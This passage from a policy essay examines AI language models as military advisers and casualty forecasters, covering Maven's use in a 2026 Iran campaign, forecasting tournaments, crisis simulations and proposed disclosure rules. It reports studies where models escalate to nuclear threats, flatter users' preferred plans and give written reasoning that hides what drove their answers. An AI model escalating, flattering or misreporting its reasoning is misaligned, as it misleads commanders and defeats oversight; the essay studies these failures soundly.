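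The comparison with a dog handler works best if the officer has had time to get to know the system. A handler may work with the same dog for years, whereas developers can retrain a program within weeks or months. Wood and Rebera note that a new version may arrive before anyone has fully reviewed the old one. An officer who receives an update the night before an operation is more like someone handed an unfamiliar dog, and much of the responsibility then belongs to whoever issued the update.

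Kahn and colleagues point out that if the people who write standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, those people are at fault. If the Israeli military did let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking them, calling the resulting errors automation bias would blame junior officers for a policy their superiors chose.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that the moral burden must stay with the humans who decide on force, but that commanders may also do wrong by rejecting a tool that could reasonably be expected to reduce civilian harm. A commander who turned down a reliable program for spotting schools on a target list would have to answer for any schools the staff then missed.

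## Language models as military advisers

A program that spots schools on a target list does one job, so testers can count its mistakes. By contrast, a language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, will answer almost any question military staff type, including how many people an invasion would kill. Its answer usually includes reasons and sometimes a percentage, so it reads much like an analyst's report, although the model produced it very differently.

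### Claude in the Iran campaign

During the 2026 war with Iran, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System included Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude onto classified networks. Language models appear to let Maven's users ask questions about its data in ordinary language. A former Maven technology chief said they can also find patterns in thousands of computer-vision detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

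Reports differ on how many targets Maven suggested. As planners prepared for the war, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Decoder, also citing the Post, reported that Maven suggested hundreds of targets and that roughly 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. Another article in The Decoder says Claude itself suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That article probably confuses targets suggested with targets struck, and Claude with Maven as a whole.

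Hudson cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes over the whole campaign. "Supported" could mean that the software proposed a target or only that it showed one on a map.

Much of what the public knows about Claude's role comes from anonymous sources. The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) recounts that the Post's main story relied on three people familiar with the system. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on that didn't directly recommend targets. On this account, it was an interface that helped Maven's other parts work together, many of which are older than any language model. The Guardian reported that Palantir's system also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. A legal assessment would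 need at least a rough estimate of civilian harm, but none of these reports describes Claude producing one. Claude's role in the Minab strike, if any, is also undisclosed.

The Pentagon has since replaced Claude. In February 2026 the administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported in October that the whole department had stopped using Claude (carried by Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). Palantir's technology chief said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam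 Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Two weeks later, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the replacement was adequate (2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*).

Michael's evidence was that Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better and found xAI's Grok much faster. Neither point shows that the new models make good forecasts. What officers had learned about when to distrust Claude may also be of little use with its replacements.

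### How a language model produces a probability

At each step a language model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a score. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a staff asks whether more than 500,000 troops are defending an island, and the model scores "yes" at 2, "no" at 1 and everything else far lower. The probability of "yes" is then:

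e² ÷ (e² + e¹) = 73 per cent

This is the probability of a word, and it may not match the probability that the troops are there. It also depends on a setting called temperature, which divides the scores before they are converted to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores give "yes" a probability of 88 per cent, although the evidence about the island has not changed.

Staff can instead ask the model to state a probability. The model predicts a reply such as "80 per cent" word by word, as it does any other text, and the figure need not match its internal scores. Users of a chat program normally see only the stated figure.

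Language models first learn to predict text under a logarithmic score, which penalises them heavily for giving a low probability to the word that comes next. They reduce the penalty most by matching the real frequencies of words, so this stage encourages good calibration. Developers then train the models further, often by rewarding answers that people prefer or that prove correct, which can undo that calibration.

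Suppose "yes" is right for 70 per cent of questions of a certain kind, and the model earns a point in training for each correct answer. If it answers "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" 30 per cent of the time, it will be right 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If it always answers "yes", it will be right 70 per cent of the time. Training therefore pushes the model's internal probability of "yes" towards 100 per cent, though the evidence is no stronger.

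The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers with its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The average gap rose from 0.7 percentage points after the first stage of training to 7.4 points after the later training.

Rewarding only correct answers also gives a model no incentive to state its confidence accurately, since a correct answer earns the same point whether the stated confidence is 99 or 60 per cent. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. On the questions above, a model that answers "yes" with 100 per cent confidence would then earn 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.40, on average, while one that answers "yes" with 70 per cent confidence would earn 0.7 − 0.21, or 0.49. On one set of test questions, ordinary training left a gap of 37 percentage points between stated confidence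 and accuracy, and the new reward cut it to 3 with almost no loss of accuracy. Overconfidence of this kind therefore depends partly on what developers choose to reward.

Stated confidence was still a poor guide to accuracy in 2026. Among language models that predicted the results of that year's football World Cup, those that stated higher confidence on average were no more accurate than the rest. Developers of forecasting programs seem to know about the problem. Most of the winning programs average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap extreme probabilities, according to *FutureEval*, a summary of research by the forecasting website Metaculus.

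### The forecasting record

With such corrections, AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people. Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots, programs built on language models, answer questions that resolve within months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and Metaculus hides their answers from the bots. It then scores the ten best bots as a team against the professionals as a team. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

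| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

According to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals' lead of 0.26 points could easily be due to chance. The sample is too small to show that the teams were equally good, and either could have been modestly better. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

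The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have exceptional forecasting records. In October 2025, the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters by July 2026. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

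De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held first, fourth and fifth place on 20 August in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete on one leaderboard. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He has been working with a company that builds AI forecasters.

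Whole systems, rather than language models alone, produced these results. The bot that won in spring 2026 ran several news searches in parallel, queried more than one model and combined the results of repeated runs. Metaculus enters its own bots, which mostly give a model a news summary and a fixed prompt. None of them reached the top ten that season. An officer who types a question into a chat window may be using something closer to these simpler bots.

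### Why tournament success may not carry over to war

Many public questions already have a good estimate, such as a prediction market price, but a staff planning a secret landing has no such price to start from. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and gives entrants the current price, which works as a forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that by August none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the price they received.

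ForecastBench also generates questions from public data series, and 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on those in July, so the market does not explain everything. Some of these questions come from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, which gives models a record on political violence. But for those questions, models can look up a country's usual level of violence and base their estimates on it. For an invasion, there may be only a handful of comparable cases, and the choice among them can change the estimate severalfold, as Leahy and King showed in 1945.

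Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo". This is sensible for most public questions, since things usually stay much the same. But a casualty forecast matters most when someone is about to break with the status quo, and the enemy may then act in ways its past conduct did not suggest.

An enemy also hides its forces and plants false evidence, while a car company has little reason to hide or falsify its delivery figures. Forecasting bots do well partly by finding relevant news, but the facts that decide a battle are often classified or not recorded anywhere. In 1945, American codebreakers could read Japanese messages but still missed two divisions on Kyushu for weeks.

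Testing a model on past wars does not show how reliable its casualty forecasts are. A model asked to forecast American deaths in the Gulf War was probably trained on text that gives the answer, 148 killed in combat. Testers could change the names and dates, but the model might still identify the war. Even if it didn't, the test would give only one result, and measuring calibration takes many. As with any adviser, nobody can score the model's forecasts for invasions that never happen.

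The tournament results still give some reason to consult a model about casualties, but they can't show how far to trust its estimate. Most of the officials in Friedman's 2025 study would have done better by answering 50 per cent to every question, so a good bot might well improve on a staff's unaided guesses. In spring 2026 the bots even outscored the professionals on questions with numerical answers, though there were only 21 of those.

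### Crisis simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put eight copies of the same language model in charge of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each copy could choose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models they tested escalated at least some of the time, often suddenly and with no predictable pattern, though nuclear attacks were rare.

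Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with people by having 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then having models simulate the players. The models and experts agreed on much, but the models' responses "can be more aggressive", as quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so it was a poor substitute for a group of people who disagree.

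Those models are long out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer ones, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, as the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, 12 of which had a deadline. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time, so neither could simply react to the other's choice. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

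| Model | Nuclear alerts, threats or use | Level of tactical nuclear use or higher | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 14% |

Both sides at least issued a nuclear alert or threat in 95 per cent of the games, but that figure is not a rate of nuclear use. Even the middle column may overstate use, because Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above tactical strikes, so a model that only made the threat would seem to count as having used nuclear weapons. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars resulted from the accident rule, although the moves it had chosen were already extreme. No model made a concession in roughly 650 choices.

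GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and all of those with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. If time pressure did cause it, a staff could get a more aggressive recommendation by telling the model the decision was urgent.

The models' forecasts of each other are especially relevant to advice on casualties. Without deadlines, the forecasts were fairly accurate. Claude's, for example, missed by an average of 85 points on a scale from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (strategic war). With deadlines, some forecasts failed badly. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide a real strike but predicted only a threat, and it lost when GPT-5.2 struck.

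Payne's game may also have encouraged aggression, because its models played national leaders in a contest that one of them would win. That task differs from advising a leader who can reject the advice.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models in a role closer to that of an adviser. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and asked eight models to recommend a course of action for a named country. For the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose from five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, and using nuclear weapons. The models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but most recommended threatening to use them far more often. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE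 to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The difference between the two studies' results suggests that a model's apparent caution depends heavily on the task. The models in Payne's study played long games against an opponent, while those in the benchmark answered one multiple-choice question at a time. Neither study included people facing the same choices, so neither shows whether officers would have been more restrained than the models. Both studies tested general-purpose models, and a military system with its own instructions and data could behave differently.

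### Answers that change and reasons that mislead

Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42 per cent of the questions, so an officer who asked it once could easily have mistaken a chance result for a consistent recommendation.

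When the researchers added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, DeepSeek chose nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often, GPT 4.2 points and GLM 4.1 points. The other five models showed no clear change. The country's name had a larger effect. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This difference is not necessarily a mistake, because states have different nuclear doctrines, and some answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English.

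Models also tend to agree with the person asking, a tendency called sycophancy. Later training is one cause, because people often prefer answers that match their views, as Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The study used questions about personal life, so the effect may be larger or smaller for war plans. But a staff's question often reveals which plan the commander favours, and a model that tends to agree will tend to make that plan's likely casualties look lower.

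Checking a model's written reasoning may not catch such errors. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. The reasoning often made a plausible case for the answer without mentioning the hint that had produced it.

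The same doubt applies to Payne's study, which draws much of its evidence from about 780,000 words of reasoning that the models wrote during the games. The study recorded the models' moves, but the models may not have made them for the reasons they gave. Long explanations can also create unwarranted trust. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that users were more confident in a model's answers when the explanations were longer, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

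### A hypothetical invasion estimate

This example is hypothetical and was not tested on a real model. A military staff is considering landing 100,000 troops on an island for 60 days. Two officers give the same intelligence file to the same language model.

The first officer writes that the commander expects a landing to be quicker than a long blockade, with fewer losses, and asks what casualties to expect given the force's freedom to manoeuvre. The model compares the operation to long land campaigns, applies a loss rate of 2.16 casualties per thousand troops a day, and forecasts about 13,000 casualties. The second officer writes that the defenders will probably fight to the death, and asks how many casualties a landing would cause. The model compares it to opposed island landings, applies a rate of 7.45, and forecasts about 45,000.

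Both rates come from the paper that the Joint Chiefs considered in April 1945, and each answer could cite real battles. The first officer's question included King's argument about room to manoeuvre, and the second officer's included Leahy's about Okinawa. Only the question differed, not the file, yet each officer would see a forecast that seemed to come from the evidence. If the model added that it was 80 per cent confident in its range, that figure would not account for the different forecast produced by the other wording.

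Human staffs also respond to hints, as MacArthur may have done after Marshall's second cable in 1945. But Marshall could hardly have kept cabling until he got a number he liked, and the first estimate stayed on file. A staff can ask a language model the same question many times in a few minutes. If the model forecasts fewer than 20,000 casualties in one run out of five, a staff that asks ten times has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one such forecast. If nobody saves the other answers, the commander will see only the low one.

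## What an AI adviser should have to disclose, and who should check it

American rules would do little to stop a commander's staff from asking a language model for ten casualty forecasts and showing the commander only the lowest. Most of these rules concern weapons that select their own targets. The ones that deal best with uncertainty were written for intelligence analysts, and the best proposals for keeping records are in bills that have not become law.

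### Rules already in force

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (last updated in January 2023), requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the weapons' use of force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) points out that this phrase still lacks a clear definition. Because the directive covers weapon systems, it largely does not apply to a program that only recommends targets or estimates deaths.

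On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, and on 5 June Trump instructed the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Hegseth's order lets officers use models in more ways, but a use can be lawful even if nobody has checked the model's accuracy.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for American intelligence analysis, comes much closer to what a casualty forecast needs. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. The directive also defines seven bands of probability, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, and bars analysts from putting a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence. These rules cover reports written for the president, but there seems to be no equivalent for a percentage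 shown beside a target on a screen.

The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to "track and evaluate performance" of their AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the act also contains a framework for assessing and overseeing the Pentagon's AI models. But Central Command is not an intelligence agency, so the duty to track performance may not cover the staff who plan strikes with Maven.

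The Pentagon also has a programme to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian harm. Its policies still formally exist, but its resources have shrunk drastically since early 2025, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The administration has tried to close the programme's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress required in 2018. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the administration can't close the center unless Congress changes the law. Another article in Just Security found no Pentagon programme to develop AI that would reduce civilian harm or help officers follow the law of war.

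Britain's rules are broader, since the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, issued in 2024, covers AI across defence, including software that only advises. Project teams must assess risks, test their systems and document the results, and senior officers are answerable for responsible use. But nobody can check the accuracy of a casualty forecast without a count of the dead, and Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm.

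International texts are weaker still. The Red Cross has recommended reviews after operations, and has urged armed forces to retest or suspend an AI system when doubts arise about its reliability or legality, but it can't enforce these recommendations. Governments that endorsed the nonbinding 2024 Blueprint for Action, from the REAIM summits on military AI, agreed that personnel should be able to understand and trace what these systems produce. At the United Nations, General Assembly resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, for which Human Rights Watch prepared its recommendations to states. That process has so far created no duties.

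### The 2026 bills

In May and June 2026, several senators introduced bills on military AI. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill applies most directly to AI advisers because it counts "lethal targeting support" as a high-consequence decision. According to *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), every such decision would need a designated person with documented authority and a practical ability to override the system.

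The Senate Armed Services Committee drew on several of these bills for its version of the annual defence bill. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, but would extend the policy to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force.

| Proposal | Uncertainty | Testing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand | People review uncertain or anomalous outputs | Throughout the system's life | Documentation and audits of high-consequence uses |
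| Schiff | Operators assess whether outputs comply with the law | Realistic conditions, with civilians present | Stores of incidents and failures |
| Kelly | Training and design help operators understand the system | Tests of how well people can oversee it | Records of targeting decisions |
| Senate defence bill | Operators learn to question and override outputs | Realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt | Data and logic behind target selection; failures and near misses |
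| House defence bill | Pentagon sets the details | Pentagon sets the details | Incident reports; rules for tracing decisions |

These are still proposals. In mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers have to agree on a single text.

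The Senate committee's record of target selection would be an advance, since investigators could see what the software had contributed. The committee's collection of failures would be less useful for judging forecasts, because forty recorded mistakes could mean that a program was wrong about 40 of 50 targets or 40 of 5,000. Measuring calibration also requires a record of the forecasts that came true.

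Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban lethal autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human judgment, but the defence secretary could waive the ban if, among other conditions, the system's error rate was no higher than a trained operator's. A system could meet that condition and still make more errors than people do if it selects more targets. For example, if people get 5 of 100 targets wrong and software gets 40 of 1,000 wrong, the software has a lower error rate but makes eight times as many mistakes. On the first day of the Iran war, American forces reportedly selected ten times as many targets as they could have processed before Maven.

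Just Security compared the Senate bills and found that none systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm before the military deploys an AI system. The bills also give little guidance on which records an investigator would need, and they do not address the pace of AI-assisted campaigns.

The proportionality rule requires a commander to form an expectation of civilian harm, but it does not require anyone to write that expectation down or compare it with the result. The Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* quotes a writer named Ezekannagha, who argues that new AI systems "do not change what the law demands" and can help officers comply by improving target validation. Both points may be true, but they do not show that existing law already covers disclosure and checking.

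### Limits in companies' contracts

For a time, Anthropic set some of the clearest limits on military AI by banning the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) treats the company's dispute with the Pentagon as a contest over who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits for these systems.

Anthropic challenged its "supply chain risk" label in court. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout* mentioned reports that the administration was becoming friendlier toward the company after Anthropic released its Mythos model. The Pentagon had nevertheless stopped using Claude by October.

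Neither of Anthropic's limits would have required anyone to check a casualty forecast. A program can recommend a school as a target without being an autonomous weapon or spying on Americans. A supplier's refusal also matters only until the customer finds another supplier. The Pentagon responded to the dispute by signing a contract with OpenAI, according to Just Security.

Contracts would be more useful if they gave the government rights over what it buys. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, recommend clauses on performance and data rights so that the military can inspect and update its models. They also want "justified confidence" before deployment, meaning documented tests that show a system's error rates and how it fails under stress. They suggest that a 5 per cent error rate might be tolerable in a program that is "just providing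 recommendations" but not in one that controls a weapon. That distinction holds only if people check the recommendations. If officers adopt a target list without examining it, as some Israeli officers say they did with Lavender's, its errors carry through to the strikes just as they would if the program controlled the weapon.

### What should accompany a forecast

An AI adviser should give a casualty forecast as a range and name the past cases behind it. For Kyushu, the choice of battle and of which troops to count could move the forecast from 31,000 casualties to 268,000, so the adviser should also show the forecast from the strongest alternative set of cases. It should state how likely the range is to contain the actual number, such as 80 per cent, because otherwise nobody can tell afterwards whether the range was too narrow. If the evidence supports only a range of 5 to 50 deaths, a single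 figure of 15 would mislead the commander, even though the commander may find the range frustrating.

A forecast used to justify an attack should also come with a list of the options the staff compared, including waiting and not attacking, and what they assumed would happen under each. In 1945 the planners gave no casualty figure for a blockade, and in 2026 Rubio left out the option of persuading Israel not to attack. Staff can't forecast the result of every conceivable policy, and requiring them to would produce invented numbers. But they can list an option and leave its forecast blank, so that whoever decides can see it's missing.

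An AI adviser should show the commander the expected deaths alongside the chance that the target is wrong, the number of civilians who would die in that case, and the age of the oldest fact the identification depends on. At Minab, that fact would have been the old building record, however recent the rest of the map was. Knowing the age of the data would not have helped in Kabul, where people misread live video, so the adviser should also give the most likely innocent explanation for what was observed, such as an aid worker loading water.

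A stated probability should come with a record of how accurate the program's estimates were when tested on similar cases. An officer who knew that record for the Air Force's overconfident target-recognition program would have ignored its stated confidence of 90 per cent. Similar cases should involve the same sensor, similar terrain and the same version of the software. A new program should carry the label "untested" until it has a record of its own.

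Caveats tend to get dropped as people pass a figure along, so software should make them hard to remove. It could block users from displaying or exporting a forecast without its range, its track record and the chance of a wrong target. In Vietnam, such a rule would have let planners see the unrounded scores behind the hamlet grades. Software can't stop a minister from reading out only the middle of the range on television. The best available remedy for that is to require any official who cites a forecast in public to publish the range and the baseline with it.

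The system should log each forecast before the decision, along with the question that produced it and every other answer the model gave. Otherwise staff can keep asking until they get a low casualty estimate. Someone outside the unit should then score the forecast against what happened. After the Kabul strike, a logged forecast of no civilian deaths would have given investigators a specific claim to test from the first day. This norm matters most because the calibration record depends on it.

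Sometimes an adviser should give no number. Trump had no apparent basis for claiming that each boat strike saved 25,000 lives, and a program that produced such a figure on request would only make it look scientific. But a refusal can hide a judgement that a rough percentage would have exposed, and Bundy's odds of 25 to 75 per cent were more informative than silence. The adviser should therefore withhold a number only when it has no relevant past cases and cannot break the problem into parts that have them. It should then write "no basis for a forecast" and give the reason. The staff must not treat that blank as zero. If the missing number is a forecast of civilian deaths, the strike should go to whoever approves strikes above the casualty threshold.

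Finally, governments should release forecasts after a set time. Historians spent decades arguing over what casualties Truman's staff had expected, and officials reportedly held back the Minab findings until after an election. A date fixed in advance would prevent people whose reputations are at stake from choosing when to release the forecasts. Governments could publish totals within a year and individual forecasts after five. An official who wanted to withhold a file for longer would have to persuade someone outside the department, with a separate case for each file.

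### A disclosure for an invented strike

Suppose a staff wants to bomb a building where it believes six militants are assembling rockets. A general must approve any strike that the staff expects to kill more than four civilians.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | One bomb on a two-storey building at 3 a.m. |
| Civilian deaths if the target is correct | 3 (80 per cent range: 0 to 9) |
| Reference class | 60 night strikes on single buildings in towns, each followed by a count on the ground |
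| Rival reference class | 25 strikes in this town alone, which give 5 deaths instead of 3 |
| Chance that the target is wrong | 15 per cent according to the program; 25 per cent according to its record |
| Likeliest innocent explanation | A repair shop whose six mechanics sleep there |
| Civilian deaths if the target is wrong | 9 |
| Expected civilian deaths | 4.5, using the program's record |
| Age of the data | Newest image: 2 days. Record of the building's use: 26 months |
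| Calibration record | Right in 90 of 120 similar cases that it rated at about 85 per cent; 110 of these used the previous version |
| Option: wait a day for a closer look | About 2 expected civilian deaths, if the look settles who the men are; 10 per cent chance that the rockets have moved |
| Option: no strike | No deaths from a strike; analysts expect rocket fire within a week |
| Lives saved by striking | No basis for a forecast: nobody has scored earlier warnings of this kind |
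| Other answers from the model | Five runs gave 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 deaths; all saved |
| Log | Entered at 9.40 p.m., before the decision; independent count due in 60 days |

An ordinary collateral damage estimate would contain only the first forecast of three deaths, and a junior officer could approve the strike. Including the program's own estimate of a 15 per cent chance of a mistake raises the expected deaths to 3 + 0.15 × 6, or 3.9, which is still below the threshold. Using the 25 per cent error rate from its record instead raises them to 4.5, so the decision goes to the general.

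The program's record is strong enough to justify that correction. If its figure of 85 per cent were accurate, the chance of the program being right in 90 or fewer of 120 cases would be less than one in a hundred. The change of version is a reason for doubt, but not for returning to the program's own figure.

The general might still approve the strike. Waiting for a closer look lowers the expected civilian deaths by more than half, but it risks losing the rockets, and the staff can't say how many people those rockets would kill. If the general strikes that night, the log will at least record that the closer look was available, what might have been lost by waiting, and that no one had a sound estimate of how many lives the strike would save.

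### Who should see what

Different readers need different things. The officer who approves the strike needs the one-page disclosure and enough time to question it. Thousands of lines of model output would make the doubtful building record easy to miss.

| Reader | What to show them | When |
|---|---|---|
| Approving officer | The disclosure for that strike, and the evidence behind any entry on request | Before the decision |
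| Inspector | Every logged question and answer, the underlying data, the casualty counts and the proposals that officers refused | At any time |
| Legislature | Calibration by type of strike and software version, total forecast and counted deaths, and the worst errors | Every quarter, in closed session where necessary |
| Public | Total forecast and counted deaths for each campaign, and AI's role in any strike that killed civilians | Within a year; individual forecasts after five |

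The inspector has to be independent of the command that ordered the strikes, the company that sold the software and the officials who promote it. In the University of Georgia's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, a critic named González objects that Gillibrand's bill would let an under secretary such as Emil Michael, a strong advocate of military AI, approve high-consequence uses.

The Senate bill would have the Pentagon's operational test office test these systems. That office has the right expertise, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. If Congress restored the money, the office could test software before deployment. The Government Accountability Office would be better suited to scoring forecasts from real strikes, since it works for Congress. It would need auditors with security clearances and people who know how to count casualties.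 They should draw on outside sources as well as the military's own counts, because a command's wrong forecast can look accurate if its count is also wrong.

Legislators can question defence officials about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm without waiting for a new law. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what members should ask. One good question would be how many of the targets that Maven's users treated as confirmed in Iran turned out to be wrong, and who counted the errors.

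An inspection also needs consequences. Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule", under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the system in comparable missions and trigger an independent review and a public explanation. The review and the explanation are clearly right. An automatic suspension could sometimes do harm, because staff might fall back on a less accurate method, and at Minab it might have switched off Maven while leaving the faulty database in use. A better rule would suspend whatever the first evidence pointed to. After Minab, that would have meant suspending strikes on sites with old records until someone had checked a recent image.

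### Objections to disclosure

There are good reasons to keep some of this from the public during a war. If militants learned that officers could approve strikes expected to kill up to 20 civilians, they might store rockets where more than 20 live. Details of a forecast could also reveal an informant or a sensor. Disclosure to an approving officer or a cleared inspector doesn't carry these dangers, and they fade with time. The total forecast and counted deaths for a whole campaign reveal almost nothing about a source.

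*Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo in which the Pentagon attributes "dysfunction" to its outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying information. If the pilot works, software could also help officials prepare old forecasts for release, which would weaken the argument that reviewing them takes too much work.

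Speed is a more serious problem. Retired general David Deptula argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine that a targeting system designed for counter-insurgency is unlikely to be useful against an opponent like China, because operations would be much faster and larger. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) raises concerns about autonomous weapons but also states that AI processes information faster than any human team can.

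But reading a page takes little time. In a sworn declaration quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a workflow including xAI's Grok had helped to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. At five minutes each, reading 2,000 disclosures would take 167 hours, which two people on duty around the clock could manage in those 96 hours. Software can fill in most of the entries. Checking a doubtful entry takes longer, but staff can do that for fixed sites before a war begins. Troops under fire need an exception that lets the full disclosure follow later, as long as the system logs the forecast automatically.

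People will also try to game the scores. A staff could give ranges so wide that they always contain the true figure, so the score has to penalise width. More easily, it could count unresolved cases as correct because nobody proved otherwise. Suppose the program in the invented strike had rated 300 targets at 85 per cent, and investigators could settle only 120 of them, of which 90, or 75 per cent, were correct. If the staff counts the other 180 as correct, the record becomes 270 out of 300, or 90 per cent, and the program looks underconfident. The inspector should therefore publish the number of unresolved cases and choose at random which ones to investigate further.

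Some events, such as the invasion of an island, happen too rarely for anyone to calculate how well a country's military staff forecasts them. An inspector can still check the individual estimates behind a forecast. In 1945, for example, the estimate of Japanese troops on Kyushu had already proved too low before the United States dropped the atomic bombs. A rule requiring staff to recalculate casualties when a major assumption failed would have been useful even though the invasion never took place.

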